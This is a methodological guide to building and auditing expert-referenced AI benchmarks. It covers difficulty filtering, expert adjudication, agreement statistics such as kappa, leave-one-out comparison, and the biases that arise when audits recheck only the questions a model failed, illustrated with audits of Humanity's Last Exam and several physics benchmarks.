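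*Humanity's Last Exam* was vulnerable to incorrect reference answers because its reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if doing so would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues later estimated that experts disagreed with the reference answers to 15.4% of the public questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports that 16 of the 99 physics questions reviewed closely had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. In their audit, Ansari, Sun and colleagues removed 86 of 202 physics questions as flawed, a broader category that includes ambiguous wording.

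*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions, confirming 668 without changes, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. A revision could be to the question, the worked explanation or the answer, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong reference answers. These audits did not cover the questions that the filter had rejected, so they don't show how much of the problem came from filtering.

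A researcher who filters by difficulty therefore needs an independent expert to check every remaining question. In the example above, the expert would check 240 questions instead of 1,000, including all 50 with wrong reference answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses this idea to look for errors. It lists 27 questions on which every text-generating model in its panel disagreed with the reference, and describes a manual check of each. In one case, the reference answers were based on a miscopied fraction.

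Comparing a model with experts on a filtered set is unfair even if the reference answers are correct. Suppose a model and a specialist each get 80% of the sound questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. On the 190 sound questions that the model failed, the specialist would still score about 80%, while the model would score close to zero. The specialist would look far better even though the two are equally accurate.

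Selecting questions with models other than those being evaluated reduces this bias. Wang and colleagues discarded or changed *FrontierScience* questions that OpenAI's internal models solved, and they expect the test to be biased against those models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a filter that used five open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) to keep the filter separate from the commercial models under evaluation. But different models often make the same mistakes. In the genetics study, five questions received two or more wrong answers, and the wrong answers to each question were identical.

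A milder filter keeps some of the easier questions. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of research-level mathematics questions, accepted a question if at most three of five models solved it. The hospital shouldn't filter on model failures at all, because its claim is about the ordinary mix of questions. To get enough hard ones, the researcher can ask doctors who aren't taking part in the test to rate the difficulty of the questions in the log, then stratify the sample by those ratings.

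### Questions on which experts agree

Researchers often keep only questions on which experts agree, because the reference answers are more likely to be right. For *FrontierScience*, the writer and reviewer had to agree on each question or discard it. Results from such a set apply only to questions with settled answers, although a hospital, for example, may most want help with questions that experts dispute.

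This selection can also inflate the expert baseline. Suppose three specialists each get 80% of questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three will be right on about 51% of questions and all three wrong on about 1%. If the researcher keeps only the questions on which all three agree and uses the same specialists as the baseline, their score rises from 80% to at least 98%. A model that also gets 80% of the original questions right, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the specialists', would still score about 80%.

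To avoid this, the researcher can have one group of experts select the questions and another take the test. The disputed questions are still worth keeping as a separate group so that readers can see what share of the question population has no agreed answer. Zhai and colleagues did this with their 689 uncertain questions.

### Several questions from one case

A single patient's record can supply questions about the diagnosis, the choice of drug, the dose and the follow-up. Writing five questions about each of eight patients is quicker than finding 40 patients, but one mistake about a patient may make all five of the model's answers wrong. If the model always gets all five right or all five wrong, the 40 questions provide no more information than one question per patient would.

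The hospital should therefore draw 40 patients at random and take one question from each, as Jenne and colleagues took one conjecture from each paper. If it can't find enough patients, or wants to test follow-up questions, it can take several questions from the same patient. The researcher should then record which patient each question came from, because the analysis has to treat questions from the same patient as a group.

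## Obtaining reference answers from experts

The hospital's researcher now has 40 questions and needs a reference answer for each. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) note in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that reference standards vary widely in rigour, from diagnosis codes already in patients' charts to the consensus of an expert panel. More rigorous standards usually take more of the experts' time.

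### One expert or two

The cheapest method is to have one specialist answer all 40 questions. Any mistakes the specialist makes then end up in the reference answers, and nothing would reveal them. Many of the physicists who supplied problems for *TheoPhysEval* adapted calculations from their own recent papers, yet Chandra and colleagues found the errors in the physicists' solutions only because GPT-6-Astra's answers differed. If the model had made the same mistakes, probably nobody would have noticed them.

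A second specialist who answers the same questions independently will expose most of the first specialist's mistakes. Suppose each specialist gets 10% of a set of multiple-choice questions wrong, their mistakes are unrelated, and each question has four wrong options that are equally likely to be chosen. They will choose the same wrong option on 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.25% of the questions. They will differ on about 19%, and someone has to decide the reference answers for those. The real rate of shared mistakes is likely to be higher, because specialists learn from the same textbooks.

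The second specialist should answer before seeing the first one's answer. Checking a finished answer is quicker, but people may accept whatever answer they are shown. In *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021), three annotators checked labels produced by computer models, and usually all three approved them. When annotators in earlier work chose labels independently, all three agreed only 16% of the time. Part of this gap may exist because the comparison covered only labels that three different models had all found, which were probably the easy ones.

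In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) had experts review 150 templates, short programs that each generate many versions of an engineering problem with a worked solution. Three experts in each branch of engineering solved one version of every template by hand and saw the reference solution only after entering their answer. The researchers also planted four faulty templates in each branch, such as one with a wrong unit conversion. Every expert rejected all four, but they knew that the set contained planted faults and may have been unusually alert. Including the planted items, 459 of 504 comparable hand answers matched the reference within 1%, and 44 of the 45 mismatches led the expert to reject the template.

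Three language models screened the templates before the experts reviewed them. A majority of the experts still rejected 15 of the 147 templates that passed, so the screening could not replace expert review.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that Rein and colleagues released in 2023, was an influential early example of validating reference answers by having other people solve the questions. Two experts in the relevant field tried each question, and its writer could revise it after the first expert's feedback. Skilled people from other fields also tried it with web access, to check that the answer was hard to look up. The best-known subset, GPQA Diamond, consists of questions that the experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. However, *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an estimate that between 74% and 100% of the Diamond answers are correct.

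When two specialists disagree, a more senior one can decide. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) used this method for 500 questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Two of four oncologists answered each question from the patient's records, without seeing each other's answers or any AI output. They agreed on 65.2% of the questions. A senior haematologist reviewed the rest, settling 28.6% of the original 500 and excluding 6.2%, which left 469 questions. This took about 1,170 expert judgments, compared with 1,500 if three oncologists had answered every question.

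Some errors remained after adjudication. The haematologist later reviewed 115 questions on which an AI system's answer differed from the reference answer, and decided that the reference was wrong on 11 of them and that both answers were defensible on another 39. The haematologist had also adjudicated the references, so an independent reviewer might have reached different totals.

### Votes, consensus and guidelines

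A panel of three or more specialists can choose the reference answers by voting. If three specialists are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, at least two of them will be right on 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% of questions.

A majority vote misses anything that most of the panel overlooks. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade photographs of eyes for damage from diabetes. The specialists first worked alone, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Individually, they had found between 74% and 82% of the cases that the consensus graded as moderate or worse. A majority vote would have found 88%, and the panel agreed on the other 12% only after discussion.

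The consensus is plausibly the better reference, because a tiny damaged blood vessel is easier to confirm once someone has pointed it out. But the same three people produced both the votes and the consensus, so the 88% does not measure accuracy against an outside standard. The specialists also said they had graded more precisely than doctors normally do.

The researcher should decide in advance how to handle ties and abstentions. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), the consensus was the majority rating among the physicians who did not abstain. For most questions, a tenth physician voted if the first ratings produced no majority.

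In a discussion, people may defer to the most senior or most confident member of the panel. The Delphi method is a consensus procedure designed to prevent this. Each expert answers alone, and a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. The experts can then revise their answers, and the process repeats until agreement reaches a level fixed in advance or the planned rounds run out. This can take weeks, and some experts may drop out.

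Experts may also move towards the majority without having learned anything. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) describes a similar problem in panels of language models answering medical questions. Before the models consulted one another, unanimous answers from three different models were more likely to be correct than those from three copies of one model. After consultation, unanimous answers were right about equally often, 73.5% of the time for the different models and 72.7% for the copies. Human experts may have more to teach each other, but the paper's advice to record votes before any interaction is sensible for them too.

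A published guideline contains the consensus of a panel, and looking up an answer may take only minutes. However, the guideline may be out of date, conflict with another country's, or not cover a patient with three illnesses. Someone still has to decide how it applies. Krause's specialists used a published grading scale and found cases they couldn't settle from its definitions. Some of them had also been using a different version of the rule for swelling at the centre of the retina, counting fatty deposits up to twice as far from the centre as the standard rule allowed.

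| Method | Cost per question | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | One answer | Nobody catches slips or personal opinions |
| One expert and a blind second solver | Two answers, and a third opinion where they differ | Both experts make the same mistake |
| Panel vote | Three or more answers | Most of the panel overlooks the same thing |
| Delphi | Three or more answers, revised over several rounds | It is slow, and experts may converge on a wrong answer |
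| Published guideline | A lookup, and a judgment about whether it applies | The guideline is outdated, ambiguous or silent on the case |

For the hospital, two specialists and an adjudicator are probably the best value. None of them should be among the three specialists whose answers will be compared with the model's.

### Instructions for the writers

Many disputes about reference answers arise because the writer left out details they could have supplied. The researcher can prevent these disputes with a page of instructions.

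**Questions should state their conventions and units.** Doctors judge kidney function partly from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. A level of 1.5 mg/dL is about 133 µmol/L, so a question that gives the number without the unit can lead to a wrong answer. Chandra and colleagues found after their final runs that two of their physics problems had not fully specified the conventions, and their grading key had to allow for the choices the models had made. They had reduced the risk of other disputes by asking for numbers instead of formulas, which people can write in many equivalent ways. One problem, for example, gave the value of every quantity and asked for two results in a stated order, format and unit.

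**It helps to list acceptable alternatives in advance**, including synonyms, equivalent forms and acceptable ranges. One of Gull and colleagues' reference answers was the signal cos(15πn/8), and a model answered cos(πn/8). These are identical for every whole number n, and two experts marked the answer correct, but the automatic check gave only partial credit. In the myeloma study, 39.2% of the disagreements that went to adjudication and stayed in the set were between interchangeable answers. Listing alternatives avoids much of the work of resolving such cases. Graders also don't have to decide what is close enough when they may already have guessed whose answer they are reading.

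**Experts should write the reference answer before seeing any model's answer.** In *DeepER-Med* (2026), experts and the language model GPT-5.2-pro jointly reviewed each reference answer, which was revised until both approved it. This may catch unsupported statements, but the references may also favour the reviewing model and closely related models. If researchers want a model to check for errors, the experts should save their own version first so that anyone can see what changed.

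It helps to record a confidence rating and a dated source with each answer. The rating shows which answers most need another opinion, and the source lets a reader check the answer later and find out whether the guideline has changed. A complete entry might read: "Halve the daily dose. Also accept: switch to a drug that the kidneys do not clear. Confidence: 4 out of 5. Source: hospital formulary, March 2026."

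### Measuring agreement

Even with good instructions, experts will give different answers to some questions. The simplest measure of how often they agree is percentage agreement. Suppose two specialists each say whether it is safe to continue a drug in 40 cases:

| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A says yes** | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| **A says no** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Total** | 32 | 8 | 40 |

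They agree on 30 + 4 = 34 cases, or 85%. But both say yes most of the time, so they would often agree even if they answered without looking at the cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Here A says yes 85% of the time and B 80%, so p_e is 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

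Kappa depends on how common each answer is. If the specialists had agreed on 17 yeses and 17 noes, and each had said yes to three of the six cases they disagreed on, percentage agreement would still be 85%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more experts. For each question, the researcher calculates the share of pairs of experts who agree, then averages these shares to get p_o. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares of each answer, pooled over all the experts. Suppose three specialists answer ten yes-or-no questions:

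| Yes votes | No votes | Number of questions | Share of pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The average share is (7 × 1 + 3 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.80. Of the 30 votes, 23 are yes and 7 are no, so chance agreement is (23/30)² + (7/30)² ≈ 0.64, and kappa is about 0.44.

Kappa can be low even when experts rarely disagree, if nearly all the answers are the same. In the first round of Gull and colleagues' review, experts made 450 decisions on templates, of which only 43 were rejections. Gull and colleagues report 89% agreement, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.589 and a value of 0.914 for Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance.

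All three figures describe the same votes. All three experts made the same decision on 134 of the 150 templates, or 89%. On each of the other 16, one of the three pairs of experts agreed, so agreement between pairs was (134 + 16/3) / 150 ≈ 93%. Chance agreement is 83% by Fleiss' formula, because 90% of the decisions were approvals, and this leaves little room to do better than chance. By Gwet's formula, it is 17%. A study should therefore publish the table of votes along with whichever coefficient it uses.

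Percentage agreement can overstate how well experts agree, because some agreement occurs by chance. In *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), experts agreed 64.1% of the time on whether to include a question. Cohen's kappa was only 0.164, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement.

None of these measures shows whether the experts are right. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) treats agreement among its own reviewers only as evidence of consistency. In one of its studies, the majority of the experts disagreed with the benchmark's label on four of 20 cases labelled "go" and one of 40 labelled "no-go", and agreement statistics can't show which side was correct.

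### Questions on which competent experts differ

The researcher should find out why the experts differ before deciding what to do with a disputed question. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts assessed research papers on whether microbes cause cancer. They all disagreed with one another on 26 of 336 multiple-choice items, but only four items involved directly contradictory conclusions. Many of the other disagreements came from different interpretations of the criteria, which a clearer question can resolve.

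Other disputes exist because the field hasn't settled the question. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested six AI systems on cuprates, copper-based materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Physicists have argued about the cause for four decades. A panel of 12 experts wrote 67 questions, chosen to cover their differing perspectives, and scored the answers from 0 to 2 on several criteria without knowing which system had produced which answer. One criterion was whether an answer presented several views where physicists disagree, so the panel didn't have to decide which view was correct.

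One question was about the evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a transition between phases of matter at absolute zero. The panel expected ten distinct points, including a peak in the specific heat at low temperatures and electrical resistance that rises in proportion to temperature. Even the best answers covered only a few of the ten.

This doesn't show how far the systems were from an individual expert. No expert in the study answered the question under the same conditions, and a panel's combined list is likely to be longer than any one member's. If a typical member would have named six points, naming six would be expert level. The prompt also asked for a concise answer, which may have discouraged the systems from listing all ten. The systems date from late 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but other researchers can reuse the questions and scoring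 criteria.

When experts disagree on a question, a researcher can drop it, accept several reference answers, or keep the whole distribution of expert answers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes studies that need a single target for each question from studies of the disagreement itself. Keeping the distribution makes most sense in a study of disagreement.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose five specialists independently write the hospital's reference answers. They agree on 34 questions and split three to two on the other six. The model matches the agreed answer on 27 of the 34. On the disputed questions, it gives the majority's answer three times, the minority's twice and a different answer once.

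| Treatment of the six disputed questions | Model's score | What the score means |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 27/34 = 79% | Accuracy on questions with a settled answer |
| Accept only the majority's answer | 30/40 = 75% | Agreement with the prevailing opinion |
| Accept either answer | 32/40 = 80% | Share of answers that at least two specialists would give |
| Give credit equal to the share of specialists who gave that answer | 29.6/40 = 74% | Expected agreement with a specialist picked at random |

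Dropping questions on which experts disagree keeps the score simple, but the test then covers less. Accepting several answers is fairer to a model that gives a reasonable minority answer. But it also makes the test easier as the panel grows, because each new expert may add another accepted answer, which may be wrong. Requiring a second expert to endorse each alternative limits this problem.

With credit by share, the highest possible score is 37.6 out of 40, or 94%, which a model would get by always giving the most popular answer. The 74% should therefore be compared with 94% rather than 100%. The researcher could also run the model many times on each disputed question and check whether its answers split roughly three to two, as the experts' answers did. That would measure how well the model reproduces the range of expert opinion, which is a different ability from giving good advice.

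The researcher should choose a treatment before knowing the scores, because the same answers can score anywhere from 74% to 80% depending on the treatment.

### Comparing the model with each expert in turn

A researcher testing a claim of agreement shouldn't measure the model and the experts against the whole panel's majority answer, because each expert, unlike the model, helped decide that answer.

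Leave-one-out comparison removes this advantage. The researcher sets aside one expert and measures how often that expert agrees with each of the others. The researcher then measures how often the model agrees with those same others, and repeats the process for every expert. With three specialists and 40 questions, the results might be:

| Specialist set aside | Specialist's average agreement with the other two | Model's average agreement with the same two |
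|---|---|---|
| A | 72.5% | 75% |
| B | 77.5% | 70% |
| C | 75% | 72.5% |

The model agrees with the remaining pair slightly more often than A does and slightly less often than B or C. The specialists do only a little better than the model's 70–75%, which might have looked poor without this comparison. These differences are also small enough to be due to chance.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this comparison into a formal test. They designed it for deciding whether a language model can replace people who label data, but it also works for short answers that either match or don't. On each question, the test records whether the model agrees with the remaining experts at least as well as the excluded expert does, and whether the excluded expert does at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both. Averaged over the questions,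 these give two proportions, ρ_model and ρ_expert. The model beats that expert if the data show that

ρ_model > ρ_expert − ε

where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues test this with a paired t-test for each expert and correct for making several tests. The model passes overall if it beats at least half of the experts. They recommend at least three experts and 50 to 100 questions, and a different statistical test below 30 questions.

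The allowance, ε, can decide whether the model wins. Suppose that, with one specialist set aside, the model is closer to the others on 15 of 100 questions, the specialist is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. Then ρ_model is 0.80 and ρ_expert is 0.85. With ε = 0.2, the value used in the paper for expert annotators, the t statistic is about −2.5 and the model wins, although it did slightly worse than the specialist. It wouldn't win with ε = 0. A pass is therefore a non-inferiority result, with ε as the margin.

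The test also requires the same experts to answer many of the same questions, which is difficult when each specialist has time for only ten. Omar and colleagues' version needs at least three expert answers to each question, but the experts can differ from one question to the next. A computer repeatedly resamples the questions, draws a small panel of expert answers for each one, and swaps one of those answers for the model's. The model passes if the swap doesn't reduce agreement within the panel by more than a set amount. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth, so a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.70 may fall no lower than 0.67.

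In Omar and colleagues' experiments, about 100 questions were often enough. Language models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or in 95 when each model used its best prompting method. The researchers recommend the test only when the experts' agreement with one another scores at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared opinion for a model to match. A model can pass while disagreeing with a minority of the experts, such as those from one specialty, so the researchers suggest running the test separately for each group that matters.

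Leave-one-out methods score a model on its agreement with the panel, whether or not the panel is right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for questions with a fixed list of possible answers, a model that always gives the panel's majority answer achieves the best possible result. A model that correctly disagrees with a mistaken majority would score lower. Because the hospital's claim is about accuracy, the hospital should still grade the model against adjudicated reference answers, and use leave-one-out comparison for the questions that its adjudicator can't settle.

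## Finding and correcting wrong reference answers

Even a careful review misses some wrong reference answers. How much they matter depends on how many remain, and on whether the model or the experts would make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the reference answers.

### How reference errors change a score

Suppose a model has accuracy a, a share e of the questions have wrong reference answers, and the model matches a wrong reference with probability m. On the questions with correct references, which make up 1 − e of the set, the model scores a point whenever it is right. On the others, it scores a point only by giving the same wrong answer as the reference. Its expected score is therefore

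score = a(1 − e) + em

This assumes that the model is as accurate on the questions with correct references as it is on the whole set.

A model that is right 95% of the time has an expected score of 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% on a set in which 10% of the references are wrong, assuming it never matches a wrong reference. A perfect model would score 90%.

Reference errors also shrink the measured gap between two models. If neither model ever matches a wrong reference, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − e. A model that is right 99% of the time would score 89.1% on the same set, so its true lead of 4 points over the first model would appear as 3.6. That loss is small, but the ratio between the models' error rates changes much more. The weaker model makes five times as many mistakes (5% against 1%), but its measured error rate is only a third higher (14.5% against 10.9%).

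When m differs between two answerers, reference errors can reverse their ranking. Suppose four of the hospital's 40 references are wrong because their writer relied on an outdated guideline. The model gets 38 questions right, including those four, which are marked wrong, so it scores 34. A specialist who learned from the same guideline gets 34 of the other 36 questions right, repeats three of the writer's mistakes and avoids the fourth. The specialist has 35 right answers but scores 37, three points more than the model despite getting three fewer questions right.

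A researcher who knew e and m could solve the formula for a, but a small check gives only a rough estimate of e. If experts recheck 40 questions drawn at random from a large set and find four wrong reference answers, the 95% interval for e runs from about 3% to 24%. For a model that scored 85.5%, with m = 0, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 88% to 100%. It is better to find the individual errors and correct them.

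### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the biology and chemistry questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29% had answers that were incorrect or misleading in light of the published literature. Phan and colleagues found expert disagreement of about 18% in their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. That rate rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count as disagreement.

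For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai and colleagues had two independent teams of experts propose corrections to each repairable question. Language models generated other proposals, and a further group of experts settled the final version. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. It asked for the rate at which the second model would accept the draft if the two models were identical. The reference answer was "less than 1", because of tiny numerical differences between hardware operations, although in theory the answer is exactly 1.

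On the text-only questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33.4% on the original set and 43.3% on the corrected one. On questions whose wording or reference answer had changed, its score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. These figures are consistent if the changed questions made up about a quarter of the set, since a quarter of that 38-point rise is roughly the ten-point rise overall.

The corrections narrowed some gaps between models, although the formula predicts wider gaps when m is zero. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 15.5 points to 11.8. Most of the change came from the corrected questions, on which Gemini's score rose from 19.0% to 48.9% and DeepSeek's from 7.9% to 47.5%. Gemini may have shared more of the question writers' mistakes, or seen more of the published answers in training. Some of the changed questions may also have had faulty wording but a correct answer, in which case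 a model that matched the original reference was right.

Using models in the repairs could introduce bias. If experts adopted a wrong answer because a model proposed it, the corrected references would favour that model and others like it. Zhai and colleagues treated the proposals as auxiliary evidence and left the decisions to experts. They also say that agreement among models does not prove an answer correct. But a question that several strong models failed could prompt another expert review, so experts probably scrutinised the models' failures more than their successes.

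### Six physics benchmarks

For their audit of six physics benchmarks (September 2026), Ansari and colleagues, a team based mainly at Yale, had reviewers put each apparent failure by a model into one of three categories:

- A **model error** is a wrong answer to a sound question with a correct reference.
- A **grader error** is a correct answer to such a question that the grader marked wrong.
- A **benchmark error** is a defect in the question or its reference answer, such as a missing assumption.

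A missing assumption counted as a benchmark error only if it was needed to determine the answer and a reader couldn't infer it from the question.

Some of the benchmark errors required little physics to spot. One question asked for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, which are never negative, but the reference answer was −√2. The algebra in the worked solution was right, but the final arithmetic was wrong and should have given 2 − √2. In another question, the particles' spins could be defined by either of two common conventions, and the resulting energies differed by a factor of four.

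Most grader errors came from automatic rules that did not treat equivalent expressions as equal. One rule gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which has the same value.

The table gives the results for GPT-5.6-Sol. The scores are averages over four attempts at each question, except for the original CritPt score, which Artificial Analysis measured over five attempts.

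| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 of 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 56 of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 22 of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 of 50 | 30 | Unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
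| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | Unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| Total | | 194 | 95 | 19 | | |

HLE-Physics is the physics part of *Humanity's Last Exam*. Of the 308 cases in the audit, 63% were benchmark errors, 31% grader errors and 6% model errors. These percentages combine two kinds of review. For the first four benchmarks, the reviewers saw only questions that the model had failed. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they checked every question they took on, whether or not the model had failed it.

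The rise on CritPt is hard to interpret because its official reference answers are not public, so the reviewers worked out their own. GPT-5.6-Sol already scored 82.6% against these on the 56 reviewed questions before anyone repaired the wording. Ansari and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from differences in evaluation, probably including grader errors like those on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. That is plausible, but either the official answers or the new ones may also contain mistakes. Only one reviewer worked on each question, and reviewers could use AI tools as long as they verified the results themselves. A separate audit by Anthropic supports the general finding. Its experts corrected 31 CritPt questions, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected set.

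### TheoPhysEval: when the model was right

For *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues asked physicists for problems related to current research, with answers that were easy to verify, hard to guess and impossible to look up. They also asked contributors not to publish the solutions soon. Some supplied results from their research notes that they had never bothered to publish. More often, contributors adapted one of their recent papers.

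One problem came from a paper about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime. The new version asked for the corresponding result in four dimensions. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to adapt the calculation and solve the equations numerically. Two of the weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the paper and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

Chandra and colleagues asked experts for the hardest problems they could devise, but kept problems that AI systems could solve. This avoided the high concentration of wrong references that filtering by difficulty can produce. Contributors still found errors in the references when they rechecked problems that GPT-6-Astra appeared to have failed. If there were five such errors, the model would have scored 88% against the original references instead of 98%.

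The one remaining failure was on a request for a differential equation whose solution matched a curve in a figure. The intended answer relied on a loose reading of the prompt, and no model found it. Reviewers following the rules of the physics audit might have called this a benchmark error and removed the question, which would have raised the model's score to 100%. Chandra and colleagues kept the question because researchers sometimes face similarly imprecise problems.

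### The danger of checking only the failures

If experts check only the answers marked wrong, their corrections can almost never lower the score, because they won't find answers that were marked right for matching a wrong reference.

Checking only the questions a model got wrong can raise its score even when there is nothing to correct. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 sound questions right, and the reviewers mistakenly call one in five flawed. If they review only the 40 failures, they remove 8, and the score rises to 60/92, or 65%. If they review all 100, they also remove 12 that the model got right, and the score stays at 48/80, or 60%.

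Some of the reviewers' decisions in the physics audit were debatable. On the four benchmarks where they saw only failures, two reviewers categorised each of 196 questions and disagreed on 56 (29%). A third review settled the disagreements. In 13 of those on HLE-Physics, one reviewer blamed the model and the other blamed the benchmark. The final count for HLE-Physics includes only eight model errors, so at least five of the 13 were settled in the model's favour. The reviewers could also see the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI system, either of which may have influenced them.

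GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored 47.3% on HLE-Physics, or about 95.5 right answers to 202 questions. Ansari and colleagues then removed 86 questions, all of which the model had failed in a separate run. If it also got all 86 wrong in the scored attempts, its 95.5 right answers were all among the 116 remaining questions, and its score on those would be 95.5/116, or 82%. Removing questions could therefore produce a rise as large as the reported one, to 78.7%, without any corrections to the grades.

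The corrected score may still be a better estimate than the original, because a question with a wrong reference should not count against a model. But nobody checked the other 104 questions, which the model had got right at least once. One PRISM-Physics question shows what the reviewers could have missed. It asked for an electron's time of flight and offered three options, but gave no distance or speed. GPT-5.6-Sol answered that the time could not be determined, so the question went to the reviewers. If it had guessed 33 nanoseconds, it would have matched the reference and the question would have stayed in the set.

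Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the original and corrected scores come from different sets of questions. They point out that the model often correctly solved questions whose reference answers were wrong, so the excluded questions are not simply ones it cannot solve. This is a good answer to the suspicion that they removed hard questions to raise the model's score, but it doesn't address flawed questions on which the model received credit.

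Reviewers checked all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, found defects in 30, repaired 29 and removed one. The score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Removing one question could have raised it to at most 62.2%, so the rest of the rise must have come from repairs and variation between runs. An assumption added in a repair may also act as a hint. Ansari and colleagues limited repairs to correcting reference answers and supplying assumptions needed for a unique answer.

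The full check also found flawed questions that an audit of failures alone would have missed. GPT-5.6-Sol had solved 36 of the original CMT-Benchmark questions (72%) at least once in four attempts and failed the other 14 every time. Reviewing only those 14 would have missed at least 16 of the 30 flawed questions. This means that at least 44% of the 36 questions the model had solved were flawed.

Many of those flaws may not have affected the grade, because a model can guess which convention the writer had in mind. But they show that a match with the reference is weak evidence that a question is sound. If 10% of the 104 unchecked questions in HLE-Physics were flawed and the model had received credit for every flawed one, also removing those would lower its corrected score from 78.7% to about 77%. If 44% were flawed, as on CMT-Benchmark, the score would fall to about 65%.

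A one-sided audit can also favour one model over another. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5 and the open model Kimi K3 all scored about 47% on the original HLE-Physics questions. After the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 78.7%, Fable 5 75.7% and Kimi K3 72.8%. GPT-5.6-Sol may be better on sound questions. But the reviewers could remove only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, so a flawed question that only Fable 5 or Kimi K3 failed would have stayed in.

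Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. They compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect standard, then use a third test only on patients for whom the two disagree. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says this is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates. The US FDA's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives special attention to its problems.

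Researchers can still learn from disagreements without changing the score. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a new test for respiratory infections differed from an established one on 86 results. A third test matched the new one on 55 of them. The researchers changed none of the original results, partly because they had used the third test only where the first two differed.

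The danger is smaller when a wrong match is unlikely. *TheoPhysEval* also rechecked apparent failures, but most of its answers were hard-to-guess numbers, and two separate calculations seldom produce the same wrong number. The main exception would be a mistake with a common source. Some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so an AI system's mistake could have entered both the reference and the answer under test. Wrong matches are much more common with yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.

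### A two-sided audit

The remedy is to also check some of the answers marked right. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* attributes this idea to Meier, who suggested in 1998 that researchers retest a random sample of the cases where the test and the reference agree, along with the disagreements. The paper also proposes a way to estimate a test's accuracy from the combined results, with approximate confidence intervals.

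The calculation is simple for a set of questions that each have one right answer. Suppose a grader marks 800 of a model's 1,000 answers right and 200 wrong. Experts review 100 random answers from each group:

| Original mark | Answers | Reviewed | Marks found to be mistaken | Estimated mistakes in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 100 | 4 | 32 |
| Wrong | 200 | 100 | 30 | 60 |

The corrected number of right answers is 800 − 32 + 60 = 828, or 82.8%. Correcting only the second group would have given 86%. The 95% interval is about three percentage points either side of 82.8%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the first group, where each reviewed answer represents eight answers. A researcher with time for more reviews should do them in that group, even though mistakes are rarer there.

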